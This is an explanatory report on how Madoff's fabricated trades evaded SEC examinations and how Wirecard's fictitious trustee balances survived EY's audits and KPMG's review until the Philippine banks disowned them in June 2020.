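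The consultants first compared the trading volume shown on account statements with the volume BLMIS had reported to NASDAQ. Statements for two Kingate funds showed trades in 44 stocks over four trading days, from 10 to 15 March 2005. The consultants took all six stocks that traded on NASDAQ and chose eight of the other 38 at random. For each stock on each day, they added up the two funds' purchases and sales and looked up the volume BLMIS had reported.

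On 14 March the two Kingate funds had supposedly traded 1,643,600 shares of Oracle. BLMIS had reported about 136,850, a twelfth as many, for its whole business. The funds' supposed volume was two to 12 times as high as BLMIS's reported volume for every stock on every day. The funds' volume should have been lower, because they were only two of BLMIS's clients and BLMIS's reports also included its trades as a market maker.

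NASDAQ's data came from BLMIS's own reports, so it was not fully independent. The consultants preferred NSCC's data, which was more complete and did not depend on BLMIS alone, since NSCC clears trades between brokers. The NSCC data showed the same kind of gap.

The consultants then compared holdings. On paper, the Kingate funds sold everything by the end of each day, leaving nothing for DTC to hold overnight, so the consultants used Fairfield Sentry instead. They worked back through its trades from its supposed holdings on 31 January 2005 to those on 26 January, when, according to BLMIS's confirmations, it owned 35,682,300 shares of the same 14 stocks. DTC held 90,200 shares of those stocks for all of BLMIS, and most of them probably belonged to the market-making business.

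That is a gap of almost 400 times, far wider than the gap in trading volume, probably because Madoff's real business was market making. A market maker buys and sells all day but tries to end the day with very little stock. The business's trades therefore hid part of the shortfall in volume, but it held too few shares to hide the shortfall in holdings.

### What the US data could not rule out

Madoff told the New York examiners that he traded for institutional clients in Europe before the American markets opened at 9:30 a.m. This could have explained gaps in the American records, because trades in London would not have appeared in the NASDAQ or NSCC data, and a foreign custodian could have held the shares.

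The SEC Office of Inspector General considered Madoff's claim that he traded in Europe very unlikely. The London exchange opened at 4 a.m. New York time, and NASDAQ's system accepted trade reports from 8 a.m., so London gave him only four extra hours. Few people traded American shares during those hours, yet he would have had to trade several hundred thousand shares of each company every day. But the examiners would have needed information from Europe to disprove his claim completely.

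Other assets were harder to check. On some days Fairfield's entire portfolio was supposedly in Treasury bills, which American or foreign institutions could have held, so no single institution could have given a total. The consultants also lacked the data to test the options trades, but the SEC could have asked the Options Clearing Corporation, which cleared all options traded on US exchanges. Its records would not have covered private contracts that imitated those options, but Madoff had said his options were exchange-traded.

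Kotz told the Senate that the missed inquiries would have exposed the fraud if the staff had followed them through. Report 468 concluded, a little more cautiously, that the comparisons would have raised a serious warning and that further inquiry would probably have uncovered the fraud. The cautious version seems right for 2004 and 2005. By 19 May 2006, however, Madoff had sworn that DTC held his clients' securities, so he could no longer have explained an almost empty DTC account by claiming that they were held in Europe.

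Only the SEC and the bodies that ran these systems had access to the trading data, so feeder funds and their auditors could not have compared the volumes, however suspicious they were.

### Why the staff kept going back to Madoff

The examiners noticed that Madoff contradicted himself. He told the New York team that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, and then "closer to 15". He said he had stopped using options in January 2004, but BLMIS's confirmations to Fairfield showed index option trades in 2005. The staff repeatedly dropped such contradictions or asked Madoff to explain them.

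The SEC did not make these checks partly because it suspected Madoff of front-running for his fund clients, using information from his market-making business. Front-running could reasonably explain his steady profits. It also requires real trades, so examiners who were looking for it had little reason to ask whether the trades existed. The Washington team focused on front-running because that was its area of expertise, and it left out the hedge fund manager's other concerns, including that Madoff had no independent custodian.

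In June 2005 a New York examiner concluded that Madoff was not front-running, which left the team with no explanation for his returns. The examiner guessed that Madoff had good information about orders in Europe, and the team closed the examination without finding out whether that was true.

Inexperience made this worse. SEC managers admitted that their specialists in investment advisers would have known to verify who held the assets, but neither team included such a specialist. Both teams also lacked a branch chief, who would normally have supervised them, and the examiners worked unsupervised for much of their time at Madoff's office.

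Madoff was also good at handling the SEC's examiners. He dropped the names of senior SEC officials, and one examiner remembered him as charming "except when he was angry with us", according to the Lincoln Daily News (2009). According to The Washington Times (2009), Kotz told senators that junior and mid-level staff had been "too trusting" and that many people did not believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme.

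Kotz also looked for corruption and found no evidence of it. Eric Swanson, the official whose name was at the bottom of the unsent NASD letter, later married Madoff's niece, but Kotz did not find that their relationship influenced the examinations.

The staff were also afraid of doing harm. The Washington team had a list of Madoff's clients but contacted none of them, possibly because it did not want to disrupt his business. In June 2005 the New York examiners asked to visit the feeder funds. Their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared that the SEC staff would be sued if the funds then took their money out. The worry was reasonable, since questions from a regulator could start a run on an honest firm. But it was no reason to avoid DTC, NSCC or the NASD, which had no money invested with Madoff.

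Kotz found that the SEC's incomplete examinations encouraged more people to invest, because Madoff himself brought them up when potential investors hesitated. In a prison interview that CBS News reported, Madoff said that some clients also asked when the SEC had last examined him, and that he gave them the date.

### The inspector general's recommendations

Report 468 made 37 recommendations, and the SEC's examination office agreed to all of them. Under the recommendations, examiners who need to know whether trades happened or who holds the assets, and who have no documents from third parties, should contact those parties directly instead of relying on the firm. When someone has made specific allegations of fraud, examiners must check a sample of trades or balances with counterparties or with bodies such as DTC, NSCC and FINRA. The SEC Office of Inspector General also recommended giving examiners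 direct access to the main trading databases, which would have made the NASD letter unnecessary.

Two recommendations dealt with the fear of being sued. The SEC should teach examiners what personal liability, if any, they faced, and its managers should make clear that they would support examiners who contacted a target's clients.

The requirement to check a sample would have covered Madoff because people had repeatedly accused him, but it would have missed a forger whom nobody had yet accused. The SEC's later custody rules partly closed this gap.

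## How Wirecard's trustee balances passed its annual audits

The SEC's staff mostly went back to Madoff for answers, but Wirecard's auditor, EY, wrote to outside parties every year. It asked Wirecard's TPA partners what they owed and the trustee how much money it held, and their answers supported the accounts. EY did not get an answer from the bank where the trustee supposedly kept the money. It still gave Wirecard clean opinions for almost a decade, the last on the accounts for 2018.

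The most detailed account of these audits is the Wambach report, which the accounting firm Rödl & Partner (2021) wrote for a German parliamentary committee of inquiry. Martin Wambach led the team, which spent a month reading EY's audit files.

### The claimed flow of money

In Wirecard's ordinary business, its own bank collected card payments for merchants, kept a fee and passed on the rest. The bank also held back some of each merchant's money for a few months in case customers demanded refunds that the merchant could not pay.

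In the TPA business, partners supposedly did this work. The main ones were Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in Manila and Senjo in Singapore, formerly called Rising Sun. They were said to serve merchants that Wirecard did not want on its own systems, such as pornography and gambling sites, or that its bank had no license to serve. The money supposedly moved like this:

1. A merchant that Wirecard had referred signed a contract with the partner. It had no contract with Wirecard, which wanted none for the sake of its reputation.
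2. When customers paid by card, the money went through the card network and a bank working for the partner. The merchant got the payment minus fees.
3. The partner kept its share of the fees and owed Wirecard the rest as commission, payable after six to nine months.
4. Wirecard had promised to cover the partner's losses if a merchant failed or a card network imposed a fine. As security for that promise, the commission went into a trustee account in place of Wirecard's own.

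The trustee accounts dated from 2015. Before then, the partners kept the commission, and Wirecard relabeled the money they owed it as security. The trustee, a Singapore company called Citadelle Corporate Services, supposedly held the money at OCBC Bank.

The faster the business grew, the more security the partners could ask for, so Wirecard could report rising profits while receiving very little cash. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), Wirecard's books for 2016 to 2018 showed about €1 billion going from the partners into trustee accounts and only €85 million into Wirecard's accounts at its own bank. Wirecard also counted the partners' share of the fees as revenue. If merchants paid €5 in fees and the partner kept €2, Wirecard booked €5 of revenue and €2 of costs, although it could receive at most €3.

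Even on paper, the partners hardly needed so much security. They could hold back merchants' money, they owed Wirecard months of unpaid commission, and some held cash deposits from Wirecard. EY's files recorded no losses between 2011 and 2018, and Wirecard's risk report for 2014 estimated the risk at €41,500. Rödl & Partner called the arrangement economically very unusual.

This arrangement also gave Wirecard an innocent explanation for almost any missing document. Wirecard could say it had no merchant contracts because the merchants had signed with the partners, and no card data because the payments ran on the partners' systems. It could say it had no bank statements because the account was in the trustee's name and the trust agreement did not entitle Wirecard to see them. EY could not observe any step in the process directly, so it relied on the partners and the trustee to describe what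 happened.

This mattered more because in 2014 the TPA business already accounted for half of Wirecard's revenue and about three-quarters of its operating profit before depreciation.

### One balance a quarter

According to KPMG, Wirecard booked its revenue from statements its partners emailed every quarter, which listed the payments they had processed and the commission they owed. The trustee also confirmed the balance in its accounts each quarter, without listing any payments in or out. Wirecard then booked a single sum to raise its own figure to match the trustee's.

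Suppose Wirecard's books showed €100 million in a trustee account at the end of March and the trustee confirmed €130 million at the end of June. Wirecard would record €30 million as received and reduce what the partner owed by the same amount. Nobody could say which days the money had arrived or which commission it had paid.

KPMG found no discrepancies between the amounts Wirecard had booked and the balances the trustee had confirmed to EY. This was to be expected, because Wirecard had copied its figures from the trustee's. The match was therefore no better as evidence than the match between Madoff's trade confirmations and his monthly statements.

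The partners' statements had no invoice numbers or signatures, which made it even harder to match payments to debts. German law requires a company's books to let a reader follow each transaction from beginning to end. According to Rödl & Partner's *Addendum II* (2021), a second report on the audit of the 2018 accounts, this was impossible for the TPA business. Although EY had not traced any payments, it recorded that it had completed its test of cash payments without objections, and cited the trustee's confirmation as the reason.

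Some money did reach Wirecard's own bank, but often from an odd source. On 30 December 2014, a Singapore company called Resource Management Systems paid €23 million toward PayEasy's debt. EY's team noted that the payer was an unknown third party, but the files show no further work on it. Al Alam was based in Dubai, yet it made most of its payments between 2015 and 2017 with German-language checks drawn on accounts at Wirecard Bank. These payments were evidence that Wirecard had received money, but not that the money came from card fees.

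By 2018 even these payments had almost stopped. The only one that year was about €15 million from PayEasy, which owed around €278 million at the end of December.

### The evidence EY accepted

Rödl & Partner listed the evidence that EY collected on the TPA business for the accounts of 2015 to 2017. Most of it came from Wirecard, the partners or the trustee:

| Evidence | Source | What it could not show |
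|---|---|---|
| Confirmations of the commission owed | Partners | Whether the merchants' payments were real |
| Unsigned quarterly statements | Partners | Whether the merchants' payments were real |
| Screenshots of test purchases | Partners' systems | Whether banks and card networks had accepted the payments |
| Summary financial figures, unaudited | Partners | Whether the partners could pay their debts |
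| File notes on the choice of partners | Jan Marsalek, a Wirecard board member | Whether anyone had vetted the partners |
| Confirmations of the trustee balances | Citadelle | Whether a bank held the money |
| Statements of payments received | Wirecard Bank | Where the money originally came from |

EY did some of this work properly. Rödl & Partner found nothing wrong with how EY sent its requests to the partners and received their replies. EY's staff also visited one partner a year, in Dubai, Manila and Singapore in turn, and made test purchases on merchants' websites. In its first report, Rödl & Partner accepted that the test purchases showed that outside customers existed. In its second, it was more skeptical and pointed out that a screenshot from a partner's system did not prove that any bank or card network had taken part.

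The partners' confirmations were therefore real external confirmations, but a partner who was helping Wirecard invent business would also confirm the invented debt. EY could have asked merchants to confirm their payments instead of relying on the partners, but Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY had tried this.

EY did try to look into the partners themselves. In March 2015 its forensic specialists asked colleagues in the Philippines to find out whether PayEasy existed. PayEasy supposedly owed Wirecard €62.5 million at the time. Its website did not work, and it had moved out of the address Wirecard had given. The Philippine company register still listed PayEasy but could not confirm whether it was active, and the phone number in its latest filing was always busy.

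EY apparently took these problems to Wirecard's board. On 13 March, the same day as the last findings from Manila, somebody who signed as PayEasy's financial controller emailed Marsalek to say that the register was out of date. Marsalek forwarded the email to Burkhard Ley, the chief financial officer, who forwarded it to EY. EY filed it without checking it and concluded that there were no objections. The email had PayEasy's name on it, but it reached EY through two members of Wirecard's board, so it was a self-produced record.

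The partners' figures contained other warnings. A credit agency put Al Alam's 2016 revenue at $3 million, while Al Alam gave EY figures in the hundreds of millions. PayEasy reported revenue of around half a billion euros for 2017 and 2018, but spent less than €300,000 a year on staff.

EY also let Wirecard report the trustee money as cash. EY's auditors had first concluded that this was wrong because the money was tied up as security. They changed their minds on the argument that Wirecard could get the money released within three months by offering a bank guarantee instead. Rödl & Partner found no evidence in the files that any bank had agreed to give one. Reporting the money as cash made the balance sheet look much stronger, and it also put the trustee balances in a category that auditors normally check with a bank.

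### OCBC and bank secrecy

Kahn cites a Financial Times report that, from 2016 to 2018, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee as evidence that OCBC held the money. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. If that is right, a truthful reply from the bank in any of those years would have exposed the fraud.

EY has argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee instead of the bank, according to a later Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The argument has some merit because OCBC's customer was Citadelle, but a customer can normally give its bank permission to answer an auditor's questions. EY could have asked Citadelle for that permission and treated a refusal as a serious warning, since an honest trustee had little to lose by agreeing. When it drew up the trust agreement,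 Wirecard could also have insisted on a right to see bank statements.

### Citadelle's two answers in 2016

EY came closest to discovering the fraud during its audit of the 2015 accounts, the first to include the trustee money. Wirecard claimed that Citadelle held about €150 million. In February and March 2016, EY asked Citadelle in writing to confirm the balances for the whole group, with a separate figure for each company.

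Shan Rajaratnam, Citadelle's director, replied in late March that on 31 December 2015 Citadelle had held "no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries" in its accounts. According to The Irish Times, this true answer got out because the people involved in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate.

On 29 March, EY emailed Wirecard and asked it to "clarify the matter". Stephan von Erffa, Wirecard's head of accounting, replied that Citadelle had meant only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash". He added that EY would "surely" get a second confirmation, because Citadelle always handled these requests in two departments. The same day, Citadelle emailed Wirecard to confirm that it did hold the €150 million, and later confirmed this to EY. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department told prosecutors that they did not know what von Erffa had meant by "direct cash".

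His explanation could have been true, since a trustee holds money in its own name and might say that none of it was Wirecard's. But only Citadelle or the bank could have told EY whether Rajaratnam had meant this, and EY instead asked Wirecard, the company it was auditing. The first answer was also better evidence than the second, because EY had asked for it directly and it went against Wirecard's interests. The second came after Wirecard had learned exactly what was wrong with the first. EY held its closing meeting with Wirecard's supervisory board on 6 April, eight days after its email.

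Oliver Bellenhaus, the former Dubai manager, told the Munich court that Citadelle's first answer "caused a lot of action" inside the company. He also testified that in later years he forged bank statements and balance confirmations on Citadelle's behalf. Citadelle received the forgeries and sent them to EY.

Bellenhaus is both a defendant and the chief witness, so he has reasons to give the prosecutors the testimony they need. But his testimony also incriminates him, and it fits the Singapore police's case against Rajaratnam. They charged him with 14 cases of falsifying documents and said that, from 2015 to 2017, Citadelle did not hold the balances it had claimed.

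If Bellenhaus is telling the truth, Wirecard could have forged even a letter that came straight from Citadelle. Auditors usually have the reply sent directly to them as a precaution, but that would not have helped if Citadelle was passing on Wirecard's forgeries.

### Irregularities in the trustee's letters

EY does not seem to have made sure even that Citadelle's letters came to it directly. Rödl & Partner found that the letters for 2015 and 2016 were not addressed to EY, and that nothing in the files showed Citadelle had sent them to EY directly. The files therefore do not establish that these letters were external confirmations.

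The letters also had flaws that a careful reader could have noticed:

- The email address on Citadelle's letterhead varied during 2016, and one version was a Yahoo address. The spelling of the contact's name varied too.
- When Citadelle changed its letterhead in late 2016, the dates switched from the English format to the German one. This fits Bellenhaus's testimony, although a date format is slight evidence by itself.
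- A letter of May 2016 placed €41.5 million for Al Alam in an account that otherwise belonged to Senjo's business.
- One account held about €84 million in November 2016, but the files had no confirmation of its balance at the end of the year, which was the date that mattered for the accounts.

EY's own background checks had found that the man who signed the May 2016 letter for Citadelle was also the company secretary of Senjo, as an identity number in the documents showed. The trustee was supposed to be independent of the partners, so that its confirmations would be a check on theirs. Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY had followed this up, and the same man still appeared as Senjo's secretary in the checks for 2018.

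Unlike earlier ones, the trustee's confirmation for 2018 left out the account numbers, which a bank would have needed to look up the money. Once again, the files did not show that the letter had come directly to EY.

### The whistleblower and the 2016 accounts

EY also had reasons to distrust the managers who were vouching for the TPA business. In early summer 2016, a partner at EY's Indian firm reported allegations about companies that Wirecard had bought in India. According to the allegations, senior Wirecard managers owned part of the fund that had sold the companies, and the Indian business was inventing sales to earn the fund an additional payment of up to €110 million. The Indian business's finance chief had allegedly also asked what "personal compensation" the EY partner would want for approving the sales.

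EY's forensic team began an investigation that September, but for months Wirecard failed to produce reliable data. On 29 March 2017, EY warned Wirecard's boards that it would qualify its opinion (state reservations about the accounts) unless it quickly received evidence on more than 20 open questions.

On 4 April the forensic team reported signs that somebody had deliberately inflated profits. It had not yet done the interviews or email searches it needed for the other allegations. The next day, EY gave the group's accounts a clean opinion.

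Rödl & Partner found that, in the meantime, EY had mostly received spoken and written assurances from Wirecard's management board. Von Erffa, whom the whistleblower had accused of directing the false sales, was among those who signed an assurance that they had no stake in the fund. In its planning slides for the same audit, EY had told its staff that statements from management were weaker than outside evidence and needed support.

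These allegations did not concern the trustee accounts, but Marsalek and von Erffa also supplied much of EY's evidence about the TPA business, so any doubt about their honesty should have applied to that evidence too. EY left its assessment of the audit's risk at "moderate".

### The 2018 accounts

By the time EY audited the 2018 accounts, in early 2019, the Financial Times had published allegations of false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore business. EY still issued a clean opinion but added a passage about the allegations. The National reports that an EY partner later called such an addition very unusual and said it signaled the firm's concern to the public.

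Rödl & Partner found that EY had largely repeated its earlier procedures. EY did not ask any merchants to confirm their payments, and it skipped even simple checks on the trustee balances, such as reading the bank's annual report to see whether deposits of that size were plausible.

Wirecard had also bought the payment systems of Al Alam and Senjo, effective 1 January 2018. The two contracts had the same price, €6.5 million, and identical technical specifications, and one of them named the wrong company. Because Wirecard now owned the systems that supposedly processed the payments, EY should have been able to examine the payments themselves rather than just the partners' statements. The files showed no full test of either system.

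### EY's defense, the sanctions and the lawsuits

EY has blamed the sophistication of the fraud and said its auditors acted professionally and in good faith, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* (2021).

Part of this defense is convincing. Wirecard's managers seem to have had help from the trustee and at least some of the partners, so EY could have sent its requests correctly and still received false answers. German standards also allowed auditors to assume that a company's documents were genuine unless there were signs otherwise. The Wambach report also has limits. It was written with hindsight, and it treated any step that EY had not documented as not taken, so it would have missed a phone call that nobody wrote down. The main report, Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags*, expressly gives no verdict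 on the audits as a whole.

Wirecard had accomplices among its partners and at the trustee, which was a reason for EY to ask the bank, OCBC, directly. To stay hidden, the fraud would then have needed an accomplice at OCBC as well, or a way to divert EY's letter. Either was possible, so asking might not have exposed the fraud, but it would have been a much harder test than the ones Wirecard passed.

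Several of EY's omissions also had little to do with how sophisticated the fraud was. Citadelle had denied holding the money, its signatory worked for a partner, and a confirmation had no account numbers. EY had most of this information in its own files and did not need forensic skill to notice the problems.

In April 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, announced that EY had breached its professional duties in the Wirecard audits. It fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed companies and banks. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The ban was probably the heavier penalty for EY, since the fine was tiny compared with the missing €1.9 billion.

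BTW Media reports that a Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they greatly overstated its assets. The court did not have to decide who had forged what or whether EY had been negligent.

Investors have sued EY for damages. Many of their cases depend on a model proceeding, in which Bavaria's highest state court decides questions common to thousands of lawsuits against Wirecard's former managers and others. In February 2025 that court ruled that the claims over EY's audit opinions did not belong in the proceeding. The ruling was open to appeal and did not settle whether EY owed the investors damages.

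## What KPMG could not verify and how the Wirecard balances were disproved

In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal Wirecard documents that credited substantial profits to 34 customers of one TPA partner. The newspaper found that eight of the 34 had shut down by the time the documents listed payments for them in 2017. Another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. On 31 October Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate these and other allegations.

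KPMG could decide what to examine, but it could not force anyone to hand over evidence. Some documents arrived months late, and almost all were electronic copies, so KPMG could not tell whether they were genuine. Wirecard kept postponing interviews with important employees. It told KPMG that its management board took no minutes and supplied a list of the board's resolutions instead. KPMG later received a resolution that was missing from the list.

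### What KPMG asked for

The most important gaps concerned the TPA business between 2016 and 2018:

| What KPMG wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| Data on individual card payments, and proof that the money had moved | Nothing for these years |
| The partners' contracts with merchants | Nothing |
| Bank statements and bank confirmations for the trustee accounts | Only the trustee's own letters |
| Wirecard's price agreements with the partners | Some of them, on 22 April 2020 |
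| Minutes of quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017 | Minutes from EY, on 23 April 2020 |
| The real companies behind the 34 customer names | A list for 2019 only |

Wirecard had told KPMG that in 2016 and 2017 its staff checked the figures on a screen with the partners, without formal minutes. But EY produced minutes for those years four days before KPMG issued its report. Either Wirecard's first answer was wrong or somebody had written the minutes afterward. KPMG did not check the authenticity of the minutes or anything else that arrived that late.

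Other documents arrived in the same rush, after KPMG had presented a draft. Markus Braun, Wirecard's chief executive, told the supervisory board that the report could still improve fundamentally and that three or four days might be decisive. The minutes of that discussion appear in *Braun Stellungnahme zur Anklage*, his written reply to the criminal charges. The board postponed publication until 27 April.

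Braun now uses the delay in his own defense. His *Stellungnahme* suggests that Oliver Bellenhaus, the Dubai manager, held back detailed quarterly reports until 23 April because KPMG might otherwise have asked for the bank records they referred to. This is a defendant's theory about the chief witness against him, but delivering documents late can indeed impress investigators while leaving them no time to ask follow-up questions.

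### Why KPMG reached no verdict

KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the TPA revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed. It blamed Wirecard's poor internal organization and, above all, the partners' unwillingness to cooperate. Its evidence covered only the dealings between Wirecard and its partners. To establish that the revenue was real, KPMG needed to trace payments from the merchants' customers.

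KPMG could still check the arithmetic for about three-quarters of the revenue, where it could at least partly compare the partners' statements with their contracts. It found that Wirecard had booked about €14 million too little profit. This shows only that somebody applied the wrong percentage to a payment total. The total itself could still be invented, even though a mistake at the company's own expense looks honest.

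KPMG could trace only €85 million to bank statements, about 8% of what the partners had supposedly paid. That money was paid into Wirecard Bank, itself a subsidiary of the company under investigation. The only evidence for the other €1 billion or so was the trustee's letters.

KPMG considered statements from the trustee's bank "absolutely necessary". Wirecard said it did not have them because the trustee, Citadelle, had ended the relationship in the last quarter of 2019, the same quarter KPMG began work, and no longer answered Wirecard's requests.

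KPMG was right that it could not prove the revenue false, but the missing evidence was itself a reason for suspicion. A company with €1 billion in the bank, publicly accused of inventing it, would normally try very hard to get a bank statement, and Wirecard had almost six months to do so. The partners might have had honest reasons to keep their customers' data private, but those reasons would not have stopped a trustee from asking its own bank for a letter.

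Wirecard presented the outcome as a success. In *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published on 3 May, the company argued that its annual audits had already verified the revenue and that forensic investigations apply a stricter standard. It added that every such investigation ends with a phrase such as "neither confirmed nor disproved". That last claim was misleading, because KPMG could give a firmer answer when it thought the evidence allowed one. On another allegation, KPMG reported that it had found no indications that Wirecard had sent money to a business in India and got it back disguised as sales.

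### The list of customers

Wirecard said the 34 names were labels for groups of merchants. A label might come from one customer and stay in use after that customer had left, supposedly because changing it was too much trouble. KPMG looked into the eight companies that the Financial Times had reported as closed and found that seven had probably stopped trading by 2017. Wirecard's explanation could account for this, but it could be tested only against a list of the real merchants, which Wirecard did not provide for those years.

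It did provide lists for 2019 naming 33 companies, and KPMG found 32 of them in official company registers. In its statement of 3 May, Wirecard turned this into a claim that KPMG had proved "beyond doubt" that 97% of its clients existed.

The registers were independent records, but they showed only that 32 companies existed. Anyone could have compiled a list of real companies by copying names from a register. To find out whether the 32 companies had ever taken card payments through a Wirecard partner, KPMG would have had to ask them.

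### The December 2019 data

During 2019 Wirecard had supposedly moved the TPA business onto its own computer platform, so it could supply payment data without the partners' help. On 15 April 2020 KPMG received more than 200 million records for December 2019, covering 863 merchant accounts.

KPMG added up the payments and compared the totals with the partners' statements for that month. For two of the three partners, it also compared the totals for each merchant account. The differences ranged from zero to 0.017%. KPMG then traced the statements into Wirecard's accounts and found that they agreed.

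KPMG also checked the data for signs of fabrication by looking at how the payment amounts were distributed, searching for unusually large ones, and checking which fields were empty. Wirecard answered the resulting questions to KPMG's satisfaction. KPMG's interim finding was that it had no significant reason to doubt that the data were authentic.

The comparison of totals tested whether the detailed records added up to the figures on the partners' statements. It would have caught a partner that exaggerated its total but supplied accurate records, but not somebody who had invented both. A forger can add up invented payments to get a total, or start with the total and generate payments to fit. Madoff's programmers also started from a total when they split a block of shares into random orders.

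The closeness of the match didn't mean much either. Wirecard had told KPMG that in earlier years it accepted differences of up to 5% between the partners' statements and the data on their systems. The figures should have agreed almost perfectly whether honest partners were now preparing their statements from Wirecard's platform or one person had made up both sets.

The search for strange patterns was a better test, since invented numbers are often too regular. But Wirecard processed real card payments in its ordinary business, so a forger there would have had plenty of genuine data to imitate. And when KPMG found something odd, it asked Wirecard about it.

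KPMG still planned to check how Wirecard had extracted the data, compare the partners' statements with money arriving in the trustee accounts, and ask a sample of merchants to confirm their payments. The merchant confirmations were the most promising check because they would have come from outside the group of companies that had supplied everything else. KPMG warned that one month's data could not support any conclusion about 2016 to 2018, or even about the rest of 2019.

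Wirecard left out most of this caution. On 3 May it called the evidence "concrete proof" of the revenue for December, even by forensic standards. The presiding judge in Munich has since said there is no sign that the TPA business existed. If he is right, the records cannot describe real payments through the partners, even if the figures added up.

### The bank documents from the Philippines

When Citadelle stopped acting as trustee, an Asian law firm took over on Citadelle's recommendation. KPMG saw no evidence that Wirecard had checked whether the firm was reliable. The management board's resolution appointing the firm was dated 20 February 2020, about three months after the handover.

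The money had supposedly moved too, from OCBC in Singapore to two banks in the Philippines. KPMG's evidence for this built up over about a month:

| Date in 2020 | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Copies of statements for two accounts at one of the banks | They named the trustee but not Wirecard |
| 4 March | An employee at a branch of the same bank said that it held the money for Wirecard | The assurance was oral and did not come from the department responsible for such inquiries |
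| 5 March | Copies of statements for two accounts at the other bank | They named the trustee but not Wirecard |
| 16 and 17 March | Confirmations from both banks, addressed to EY, that named Wirecard companies as the owners | KPMG had only scans, which came from EY |

Each of the four accounts received €1,000 in early December 2019 and a much larger sum on 16 December. At one bank the €1,000 arrived on 1 December, a Sunday. Some banks open on Sundays, so the date proves nothing, but it was worth asking about.

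At the other bank, KPMG noticed that the balance the bank had supposedly confirmed for each account for 31 December was €1,000 lower than the balance on the statement. Wirecard's side said that the €1,000 was the trustee's own money, paid in to open the account, and that the bank had confirmed only the part that belonged to Wirecard.

This explanation could have been true only if the bank kept track of which money in the trustee's account was Wirecard's, and nothing on the statements suggested that it did. Both of the conflicting documents were supposed to come from the bank, so the bank was the right place to ask about the discrepancy. Instead, KPMG received an explanation that was consistent with both documents but did not help it determine whether either was genuine.

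KPMG wanted both banks to reply to it directly, through the departments responsible for such inquiries. It did not get those replies before it finished, and the reason given was the coronavirus pandemic. This was plausible in the spring of 2020, although the banks had supposedly written to EY in March. KPMG reported that it could not yet judge whether the confirmations were reliable.

Even genuine confirmations of a balance in December 2019 would not have shown where the money had come from, so KPMG could not have used them to establish that Wirecard had earned the revenue of the three previous years. OCBC's records would have been more useful, because if the money had really left Singapore for the Philippines, OCBC would have had a record of the transfer.

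### June 2020

EY had accepted the trustee's word when auditing earlier years' accounts, but it still had to give an opinion on the 2019 accounts. In June 2020 it contacted the two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, directly. Both said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a client. Wirecard disclosed the €1.9 billion gap on 18 June and collapsed that month.

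The banks' answers contradicted the branch employee who had reassured KPMG in March. News reports later linked junior employees at both banks to the false documents, though it is unclear whether any of them was the person KPMG spoke to. KPMG had gone to the right institution, but a branch employee could be mistaken or helping the forger, which was a good reason to insist on an answer from a central department.

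At least one forgery also came from inside Wirecard's head office. The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports, citing people familiar with the case, that Stephan von Erffa, the former head of accounting, admitted forging documents that KPMG had requested. He described a fabricated payment authorization as an isolated event. KPMG had stated that it assumed its copies matched the originals, but in this case no genuine original existed.

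### The convictions in Singapore

On 22 September 2025, a Singapore court convicted Citadelle's director, Shan Rajaratnam (whom the police call R Shanmugaratnam), over 13 false confirmation letters that had supported Wirecard's earlier balances. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026), he issued the letters between March 2016 and April 2018, claiming that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion for Wirecard. On 6 January 2026, the court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

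The same court sentenced James Henry O'Sullivan, a British businessman, to six and a half years in jail for persuading Rajaratnam to write five of the letters. O'Sullivan's lawyer had asked for a fine or 16 weeks in jail and argued that nobody had shown his client benefited, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years jail for Sporean*. Both men said they would appeal.

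The court found that Rajaratnam had meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors to keep his business relationship with O'Sullivan, Jan Marsalek and Bellenhaus. The trustee therefore depended on the people whose claims it was confirming.

Rajaratnam also prepared seven letters for a second Singapore company, Strategic, after Wirecard's auditors had asked it to confirm what it held. The letters claimed balances between about €30 million and €55 million. The earliest dates from 29 March 2016, the day Citadelle reversed its answer about the €150 million. A director, Thilagaratnam, signed all seven at Rajaratnam's request, without looking at Strategic's bank account or asking what the letters were for. The Singapore Police Force's *Director convicted and jailed four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence* (2024) announced his jail sentence.

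His case differs from Rajaratnam's because the court punished him for carelessness. An auditor who received one of these letters would have had the genuine signature of an outside company's director, who did not know whether the letter was true.

Two former Wirecard employees in Singapore had received prison sentences earlier. Their superior, Edo Kurniawan, was still at large when PYMNTS's *Two Former Wirecard Executives Sentenced to Prison in Singapore* reported on their cases.

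### Braun's defense in Munich

Munich prosecutors put the damage from the fraud at €3 billion. They say that Wirecard was losing money and that Braun and his accomplices kept it going with bank loans. Braun says that the TPA business was real and that Marsalek's group stole the profits without his knowledge.

The answers from the Philippine banks showed that the documents were forged and that the money was not there, but this would also be true if Marsalek had stolen the money and used the forgeries to hide the theft. The letters from Singapore leave the same possibility open. To decide whether the money was stolen or never existed, the court needs evidence about the business itself.

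In Braun's defence, *Braun Stellungnahme zur Anklage* includes tables of transfers between companies; one table lists 255 payments worth about €99.8 million. Such payments show that money moved, but they would support Braun's account only if they could be traced back to merchants and card fees. *Wirecard boss's lawyer calls allegations absurd in fraud trial* reports that his lawyer, Alfred Dierlamm, told the court that Braun never sold his Wirecard shares and took the initiative in calling in KPMG. Dierlamm argued that a gang leader would hardly have acted this way.

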